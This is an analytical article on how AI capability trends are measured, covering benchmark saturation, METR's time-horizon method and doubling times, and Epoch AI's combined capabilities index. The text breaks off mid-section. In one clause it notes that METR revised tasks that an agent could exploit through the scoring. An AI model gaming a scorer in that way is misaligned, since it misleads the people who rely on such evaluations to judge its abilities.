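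| Benchmark | Best or leading scores | When it stopped separating the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 5% (2021); 94.8% (late 2024) | Around the end of 2024 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% (o1, 2024); 96.7% (o3, December 2024) | Early 2025 |
| ARC-AGI, semi-secret set | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 75.7% and 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | Unclear; a harder version followed in 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% (June 2023); 47% (February 2024); 70% (September 2024); 87% (July 2025); 93% (end of 2025); 95% (2026) | Early 2026 |
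| SWE-bench Verified | Almost 0% (early 2024); 41% (late 2024); over 60% (mid-2025); 80.9% (February 2026); 93.9% (later in 2026) | During 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 2% (2024); about 25% (GPT-5, 2025); 38% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025); 87% (June 2026, corrected version) | Not clearly by June 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 5% (early 2024); 26% (August 2025); 38.3% (end of 2025) | Still useful at the end of 2025 |

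AIME 2024 is the clearest case of a used-up benchmark. In December 2024, o3 scored 96.7%, or 29 correct answers out of 30, so no later model could beat it by more than one question. A benchmark that the leading models have saturated can still measure weaker ones. For example, s1, the model in the 2026 Report's chart of test-time compute, scored between 50% and 57% on AIME 2024.

GPQA Diamond lasted longer. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking last updated on 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from February still led with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions correct. The 15 best models were within three points of one another, which is about the sampling margin for a single score at that level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost more than 30 times as much per token as MiniMax-M3, but their scores of 93.43% and 92.68% differed by only one or two questions, so the test could no longer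 show whether the more expensive model was better.

Sources also give different GPQA scores for an earlier model, the o1 preview: 50% in a table from Epoch AI, 70% in the 2025 Report and 78.3% on OpenAI's slide. The strict answer format in Epoch AI's tests might explain the low figure. The discrepancy matters because the 2025 Report used this model to date when AI matched experts. The long-term trend does not depend on that score, because Grok 4 had reached 87% by July 2025.

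On SWE-bench Verified, a pause in progress was easy to mistake for saturation. In February 2026, Stanford HAI found that the ten best models scored between 70.8% and 76.8% using the same scaffold, with four at exactly 72.8%. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the dataset. A later score of 93.9% showed that scores could still rise, although memorisation makes it hard to say how much of the increase came from better programming.

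Stanford HAI reports SWE-bench Verified results on two different scales, which could confuse readers. In its overview, it states that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. Those figures are relative to a human baseline, whereas the top score of 76.8% in its own ranking is the share of tasks solved. Someone who read "close to 100%" as a raw score would wrongly conclude that models had solved nearly all the tasks in 2025.

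### Replacements wear out too

Test designers usually respond to saturation with a harder version, which can separate models that scored almost the same on the original. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, has more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro separated leading models for about two years, but by early 2026 the 15 best models all scored between 87% and 91%.

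Models used up ARC Prize's puzzles faster. The second version came out in 2025, and a model had reached 84.6% by February 2026. By September, OpenAI's Astra had almost completed the third. At this pace, an annual publication can easily miss most of a test's useful life.

In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of its benchmarking team explain why they find saturation less alarming than it seems, and discuss how AI can speed up the development of new tests. Epoch AI's newer benchmarks include MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks developed with METR, and a FrontierMath set of research problems that nobody has solved. A model can't have memorised the solutions to those problems, as it could with older tests.

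### The FrontierMath forecast

The 2026 Report includes a forecast that readers can now compare with results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% on "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems" by 2027, and the same chance of scoring 75% by 2030. Both levels looked distant at the time. The technical supplement put GPT-5 at about 25% and o4-mini at about 20%, although Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 38%.

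By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the corrected version of Tiers 1 to 3. AI had therefore passed both levels within five months of the 2026 Report's publication, and the second at least three and a half years early. This probably holds whether "undergraduate-level" means all three tiers together or only the easiest problems, because the model probably did at least as well on the easiest ones.

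The benchmark's correction matters more. The experts presumably had the old version in mind, and Epoch AI's first review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A model that solved 87% of the sound problems but got no credit for the faulty ones would have scored about 58% on the old version. That score would have met the forecast for 2027 but not the one for 2030.

The early result does not prove that the experts forecast badly, since it is only one outcome and their even odds allowed a fair chance of earlier success. But the forecast is no longer useful for predicting the future of AI in mathematics, and a reader today will find nothing in the 2026 Report to indicate that.

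### How other organisations retire a benchmark

Vals AI labels a used-up benchmark most plainly. It puts "Archived Benchmark" at the top of its GPQA Diamond page and explains that it no longer tests new models on the benchmark because performance has saturated. The old results remain available, but visitors learn before seeing any score that the top of the ranking means little.

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified for different reasons: faulty tests and contamination. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI searched that benchmark for memorised tasks too and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified is more credible because it helped create the benchmark, but it also competes with the other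 companies on the ranking, so an independent organisation would be a better judge of when to retire a test.

Epoch AI has begun to fill part of that role. The Benchmark Reviews that Stewart announced sort benchmarks into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". These assessments can change as evidence accumulates. In 2025, Epoch AI described the error rate in SWE-bench Verified as "relatively low", but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The labels are about quality, however, and a benchmark with perfect questions could still be saturated.

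Stanford HAI defines saturation in its text and lists among its main findings that tests intended to last for years now reach saturation in months. The 2026 Report's capability sections lack this concept. Several of Stanford HAI's charts also have a line for the human baseline, but its charts of individual benchmarks don't label saturation, so readers have to apply the definition themselves.

### Labels and the value of old tests

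A saturated test can still be worth keeping in a chart. MATH gives the 2026 chart its clearest record of the difference reasoning systems made. Old tests can also show progress in efficiency. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI found that GPT 5.2 used about 23,600 tokens per question to score 91.67%, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol used about 4,800 to score 95.20%. The 2025 Report similarly charted how many words a dollar could buy at a fixed MMLU score. Stewart reports a more recent estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls about thirteenfold a year.

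Old tests also help track the spread of abilities to smaller models. Vals AI's ranking has the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B at 88.89% on GPQA Diamond, above Stanford HAI's expert baseline. For a government worried about who can get advanced scientific help, that may matter more than which company leads by half a point.

A continuous chart can mislead when the test or the scaffold changes. Epoch AI's default graph of SWE-bench Verified now shows only results from after the February 2026 upgrade, because the older ones are not comparable. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI keeps the uncorrected version on a separate page marked "old". Both choices break the long record that makes an old test valuable, but joining the two sets of scores would show a jump that had little to do with the models.

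Labels also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the highest attainable score is often unknown. A reader might take "saturated" to mean that AI has mastered the whole subject. A label can also come too early, as it would have for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 if the writers had relied on the slowdown alone.

Leaving out the label is the greater risk in a publication for policymakers. A line that flattens near the top of a chart looks like a slowdown in AI, and the 2026 Report includes a scenario in which progress stalls before 2030. An official who doesn't know that MATH scores can barely rise any further could take the flat line as evidence for that scenario. The report could add a label without judging the whole benchmark. A dashed line at the estimated maximum score would be enough, with a caption noting that leading systems had been within a few points of it on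 MATH since late 2024.

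## What does the task-length chart measure, and why does it use an 80% success rate?

The time-horizon chart in the 2026 Report plots task length instead of scores, so it has no maximum of 100%. At an 80% success rate, AI systems in 2019 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a few seconds, and by late 2025 they could complete tasks that take about 30 minutes. The data come from METR, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

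A time horizon expresses the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not the time an AI agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of its latest measurements.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues measured time horizons in five steps:

1. **Tasks.** They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take people between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 range from a minute to 30 hours, and seven research projects have a fixed length of eight hours. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules.
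2. **Human times.** Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.
3. **AI runs.** Each agent attempted each task about eight times. A program scored every attempt, and the researchers counted it as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.
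4. **Curve.** For each agent, the researchers fitted an S-shaped "logistic" curve of success against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two. Groups of similar tasks got less weight per task, so that no single group dominated.
5. **Horizon.** The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

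If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the agent's 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of its curve, the predicted chance of success is:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

For a task exactly as long as the 50% horizon, *t* ÷ *h* is 1 and the formula gives one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

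horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For *p* = 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. The 80% horizon is close to the 50% horizon when the curve is steep and much shorter when it is flat. In the original measurements, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

### A worked example at four hours

In one section of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues put the best systems at just over two hours for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. In the next section they give about 30 minutes for 80%. Rounded horizons of 2.5 hours and 30 minutes differ by a factor of five, which makes *β* about 0.86. The formula then gives the success rate for any length:

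| Task length | Implied success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2.5 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 40% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 16 hours | 17% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The Report's technical supplement gives a lower success rate for four-hour tasks, below 25%. The two figures are compatible if the lower one is an average for all tasks of four hours or more. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, and the curve's average between four and 30 hours is about 23% if the tasks are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale.

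Actual results can also differ from the smooth fitted curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4% of its attempts at the eight-hour research projects, while o3, released two months later, succeeded in 40%. A few such projects can put the observed success rate on long tasks well above or below the fitted rate.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler curve, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human time. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by the length of the 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours, this curve gives a 33% success rate at four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. The measured gap between the two horizons is wider, so the logistic curve fits this pair of numbers better.

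An AI system with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same consistency across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail again if it is rerun.

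### Contractors' time and maintainers' time

METR mostly timed contractors who had never seen the software before, so their times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

METR timed repairs to its own code and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. In one case, the staff needed less than five minutes to add comments to ten files, while a contractor needed 93 minutes. Three AI models made about 30 attempts at this task, and none succeeded. The contractor's time predicted these failures better than the staff's time, which made the task look easy. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a 30-minute task on the chart might take an experienced maintainer two to six minutes. But METR compared times on only four repairs, so this conversion is very rough.

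METR also estimates task length from successful human attempts only, which tends to make tasks look shorter than they are because people who struggled and gave up don't affect the average. The effect is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human attempts, the contractors' 50% time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task, and because some contractors lacked the right expertise.

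### Seven months or four?

The International AI Safety Report contains figures that imply quite different rates of growth. To compare them, divide the time elapsed by the number of doublings:

doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(final horizon ÷ initial horizon)

The First Key Update reports that the best 50% horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The 2026 Report says that the 80% horizon rose from under 10 minutes to about 30 minutes in a year. Just before the 2026 Report came out, METR revised its own growth rates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

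| Source | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | 50% | One year to 2025 | At most 4.4 months |
| 2026 Report, text | 80% | One year to late 2025 | At most 7.6 months |
| 2026 Report, chart caption | 80% | "Recent years" | About 7 months |
| Kwa and colleagues | 50% | 2019–2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| Kwa and colleagues | 80% | 2019–2025 | 204 days (6.7 months) |
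| METR, revised | 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, revised | 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |

The difference has much more to do with the period measured than with the success rate, since Kwa and colleagues found almost the same long-run growth at 50% and 80%. The seven-month figure in the chart's caption is an average over six years, and progress was faster near the end of that period. Because the caption calls it the rate "in recent years", readers could mistake it for the current pace.

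The year-on-year figures are also imprecise. The 18 minutes matches METR's estimate for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and the "over two hours" matches its estimate for GPT-5, from August 2025. Those models are nearly 14 months apart, which gives a doubling time of about 4.7 months. At the 80% success rate, "under 10 minutes" could mean nine minutes or six. Growth from six minutes to 30 in a year would be a doubling every 5.2 months, so the Report's 80% figures do not rule out a pace faster than the one in its caption.

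The projected task length for 2030 depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 30 minutes in December 2025, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 64 hours, or eight working days, by January 2030, after seven doublings. A horizon that doubles every four months reaches about 2,400 hours, or more than 14 months of full-time work, after just over 12 doublings. Bengio and colleagues project tasks lasting "several days" by 2030, which fits the slower rate. They do not show the result for the faster rate, though their First Key Update implied a rate close to it.

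An error in the horizon affects the forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, a trend starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes reaches a month of human work after 4.8 years. If the true horizon were half as long, the trend would get there about 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would get there 4.8 years later. METR therefore considers the slope of the trend more important than any one model's horizon.

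### Why 80%?

The International AI Safety Report gives no reason for using an 80% success rate when it discusses the chart. It does caution that even 80% is probably lower than many professional settings would require before letting an AI system work on its own. A 50% rate would fall further short, which is probably why the report uses 80%.

METR's main measure is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated the 80% horizon to check whether their choice of 50% had affected the trend. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of their paper's main authors calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

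The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR cannot fit its upper part separately. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the whole curve may flatten and the 80% horizon may shorten, even though the agent has not become worse at any task.

Failures on very easy tasks can also distort the result. The curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few careless mistakes make it much flatter. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change improved the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

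When METR tried other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Random errors in the human times probably also lower the 80% horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for these errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, although METR can't rule out an increase anywhere from zero to 50%. The 2026 Report's 30-minute figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

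An even stricter success rate would be impractical to measure. For a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Despite its weaknesses, 80% is a sensible choice for policymakers, who could easily mistake a 50% horizon for the length of work they can delegate. It also has a technical advantage, which has grown since the Report came out, because the strongest models METR has measured still have 80% horizons of only an hour or two, while their 50% horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks available.

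The chart would have been better with both lines. The fivefold gap between them shows how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer, which can't be seen from a single line. Including both would also have connected the 2026 Report to the First Key Update. Without that connection, a reader who saw "over 2 hours" in October 2025 and 30 minutes in February 2026 could conclude that AI had become worse.

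### Clean tasks, mostly in software

Bengio and colleagues write that the measure may overstate progress because its tasks lack "messy" features of real software work, such as limited resources, incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. They also point out that success declines as tasks get longer, so production-ready reliability may require innovations. Projections for fields outside software are scarce, and it is unclear how far the gains will carry over to work where training data is limited or quality is hard to judge.

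Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of messiness by scoring the longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the environment changes while the agent works. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature reduced the success rate by roughly eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. But success rose about as fast over time on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. The task lengths on the chart are therefore a poor guide to how well AI does messy work, but the rate at which they grow may be a better guide to how fast it is improving at such work.

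The results vary by field. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to see and operate a computer screen. The First Key Update mentions, on less robust evidence, that screen-based work and self-driving may be improving at a similar rate from a lower level. For some kinds of work, length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success on freelance programming jobs and their price, which should be a fair guide to working time, and METR has no explanation for this.

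Automatic scoring is another limit. Developers train their models on tasks that a program can score, so METR expects its tasks to favour AI unless they are more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which would be hard to achieve.

### METR's revisions in 2026

METR replaced the task suite behind the chart on 29 January 2026, five days before the 2026 Report came out. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could exploit the scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

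The new tasks changed the horizons of individual models considerably:

| Model | Earlier 50% horizon | Revised 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

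The task-length estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated growth since 2023 became faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The models hadn't changed, so the revision shows how much the trend depends on which tasks METR includes.

METR then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March. The old calculation included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. But the penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, which is another reason to think the 2026 Report's chart shows them slightly too low.

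After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. This gap was wider than in the original study. METR also tested whether the published tasks, about 15% of the suite, had inflated the result. Without them, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Most of the fall came from removing a handful of research projects on which the model did exceptionally well.

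By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded version as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the series had ended with that model. The time-horizon scale has no maximum, but the suite limits how high METR can measure in practice, because measuring a horizon requires enough tasks that are longer than it.

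### Too few long tasks

The most common criticism is that a few tasks have too much influence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lasted between one and four hours, the range that determined the trend in 2025. A developer that happened to train its model on similar work could therefore greatly lengthen the model's time horizon without making it more capable in general.

METR largely accepts the point about the number of tasks. Its researchers chose quality over quantity in the original suite, and they write that the small number of longer tasks is now becoming a problem. They also ask readers to take the margins of error seriously. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% range from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR calculates these ranges by repeating the analysis on thousands of random selections from its tasks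 and attempts. An unusually easy or hard selection moves every model's estimate in the same direction, so comparisons between models and the slope of the trend are more certain than any single horizon. The caption of the 2026 Report's chart omits this uncertainty.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. A contributor to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that the existing human times took several researcher-years to produce. They expected the difficulty of adding tasks to grow exponentially with task length, and the results to become less meaningful because most jobs of more than 16 hours are not self-contained. *BRIDGE* (2026) raises a related objection, that every new benchmark needs its own study of human times, and proposes predicting those times from the performance of AI models instead. This would save money, but the predicted times would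 no longer be an independent check on AI performance.

Other critics argue that METR should compare AI agents directly with the people it timed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* does this by setting the horizon at the task length where people begin to outperform the agent. The figure in the title is absurdly high because Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with METR's contractors. If people with better incentives did twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. A measure this sensitive to one assumption is unusable for now, but the exercise shows that METR badly needs better data on how people perform on long tasks.

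### Does each doubling mean the same?

Each doubling of the horizon takes up the same space on a logarithmic chart but doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI systems and compared the results with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

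The flat region matters particularly for the 80% chart, because the rise that Bengio and colleagues report for 2025, from under 10 minutes to about 30, probably lies mostly or entirely within it. A modest gain in ability could therefore have produced a large gain in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow for the flat region, predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's curve by all 12 of their measures. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

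It is harder to tell whether that growth will stay exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data and found that steady and accelerating growth fit it equally well. The horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is steady, and possibly as early as mid-2028 if it accelerates. METR argues that its simple trend fits the data very well and that more complicated curves would risk fitting noise. It also acknowledges that an AI system able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to accelerate before such a system arrived.

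The same reanalysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. This seems doubtful, because METR fits its curve directly to successes and failures on both easy and hard tasks, so the variation already makes the curve flatter. When METR tried other curves, the 80% horizons were often longer.

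### Days-long tasks by 2030

The first results of 2026 were ahead of the 2026 Report's projection. With a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would have grown from 30 minutes in December 2025 to about 37 minutes in February. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 70 minutes, a level the projection would not have reached until August. Part of the difference comes from the new tasks and the corrected curve, so the real lead was probably shorter than six months.

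Comparing models at a 50% success rate avoids most of that problem. On the revised suite, the best horizon rose from two hours for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every four months. With the lower figure of seven hours and 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would still be about 5.5 months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly reports tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

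Separate tests by the British government's AISI also found rapid progress. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI's tasks and success rates differ from METR's, so its results support the direction of METR's trend but can't confirm the doubling time.

If growth continued at even the slower rate, the 80% horizon would pass 16 hours in late 2028. METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, and it has not published horizons for the strongest models of late 2026. To find out whether AI agents can complete days-long tasks with 80% success, METR would need a new set of tasks of that length and people willing to be timed doing them.

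## Why does the report not use one combined index?

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It could continue a trend after a single test, or METR's set of timed tasks, no longer has items that are difficult for models. No edition of the International AI Safety Report charts one.

In the 2025 Report, Bengio notes that no comprehensive, consistently updated index of AI capabilities exists. A year later, Bengio and colleagues write that AI performance is difficult to assess "with a single metric" because it varies so much between tasks. They add that there is no comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities, so policymakers have to work with "a patchwork of benchmarks and sources".

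None of these statements records a decision to reject an index. The remarks about missing syntheses describe a gap in the evidence and sound more like regret than opposition to an index. The remark about a single metric comes closer to a reason for not using one, but section 1.2 of the 2026 Report does not name any index that was considered and rejected.

### Was an index available in time?

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* announced a composite index based on nearly 40 benchmarks. The index's scale depends on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the announcement dates from the second half of that year. Epoch AI promised a full paper "soon". That paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), appeared around the start of December, and its forecasts start from October.

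The index was therefore almost certainly public before the 2026 Report's cut-off at the start of December 2025, but probably only by weeks. The paper that explains it came out at about the same time as the cut-off.

The Report's writers almost certainly knew about the index. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, belonged to the 2026 Report's writing group, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, the second author, was an informal reviewer. The index also draws on the same Epoch AI collection as the Report's main score chart. The most likely reason for its absence is that the method was only weeks old and had no published paper, which made it too late for a text that had to go through several rounds of review.

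The 2026 Report states that there is no continuously updated synthesis. This is debatable, because Epoch AI updates its index as new results come in. The statement holds only because the index isn't comprehensive. The index covers only what benchmarks test, and few benchmarks test housework or conversation in Hausa.

### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each AI model gets an ability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A logistic curve links them:

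score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as ability increases. The equivalent term in educational testing, according to *A Benchmark Is a Sensor*, is "discrimination", meaning how sharply a question separates people near a given level. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates similar models better but saturates sooner, so it is useful over a narrower range.

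A computer estimates all these numbers at once. In the paper, it starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index also uses Bayesian modelling, a statistical approach that gives each result a range of uncertainty.

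The data can't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, 150. Readers can say that one gain on this scale is twice as large as another, but not that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the zero is arbitrary.

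### An example with two models and two tests

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. An older model takes both tests, but a newer one takes only the hard test.

1. The older model scores 88% on the easy test. The log-odds of 88% are about 2, so its ability is 2.
2. The older model scores 12% on the hard test. The log-odds are about −2, so the test is two units above the model's ability and has a difficulty of 4.
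3. The newer model scores 73% on the hard test. The log-odds are about 1, so its ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, or 5.

| Model | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Newer | 5 | 99% (predicted) | 73% |

On the easy test alone, progress would seem to be running out, because the score can rise only from 88% to 99%. On the combined scale, the newer model is three units ahead. When later models approach the top of the hard test, an even harder test can extend the scale in the same way, as long as some models take both.

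The comparison depends entirely on the older model, the only one with results on both tests. If it had scored 8% on the hard test instead of 12%, the test's estimated difficulty would be 4.4 and the newer model's estimated ability 5.4, even though the newer model's own results were unchanged. The real index has many overlapping models, so one odd score matters much less. The overlap is least informative at the top of the scale, where few models have done well on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks.

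### What an index adds

The main advantage of a combined index is that it can track progress over a long period by linking overlapping tests. Neither FrontierMath nor WinoGrande could cover the whole period alone. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and the much stronger GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both come close to 100% on WinoGrande.

On the paper's scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line, and the method did not force this, because its formula contains no dates. The scale also makes it easier to express a lead in months than a percentage on one benchmark does. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

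The index also depends less on the quirks of any one test. Ho and colleagues checked how well the index predicted METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models to fit the relationship and the rest to test it. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average. The index scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

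SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², even though both it and most of METR's tasks involve software. FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 was higher than the index's, but only about ten models had results on both FrontierMath and METR's tasks, and a high R² is easy to get with so few models. A small sample may also partly explain SWE-bench Verified's negative R². Even so, the comparison suggests that the index predicts how AI will do on a different kind of test better than a typical single benchmark does.

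### What does a point mean?

Epoch AI calls a value on its index "an abstract number". In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch staff acknowledge that the index has no human baseline and that no value corresponds to human-level AI. An official cannot tell from a score of 150 what a model can do. A time horizon of two hours is much easier to understand, although it covers a narrower range of work.

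One remedy is to convert the points back into benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* places a version of GPT-5 mini at about 142 points. That model scored 78% on a mock AIME exam and 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower, scored 8% on FrontierMath. The conversion makes the points concrete, but it brings back the separate scores the index was supposed to replace.

Ho and colleagues offer two other ways to interpret scores on their scale. One is to express progress in multiples of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is 1.05 units. By that measure, o1-mini was about half a jump better than GPT-4. They concede that people's sense of such a jump is vague, and the measure helps only readers who have used both models.

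The other translation turns ability into a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

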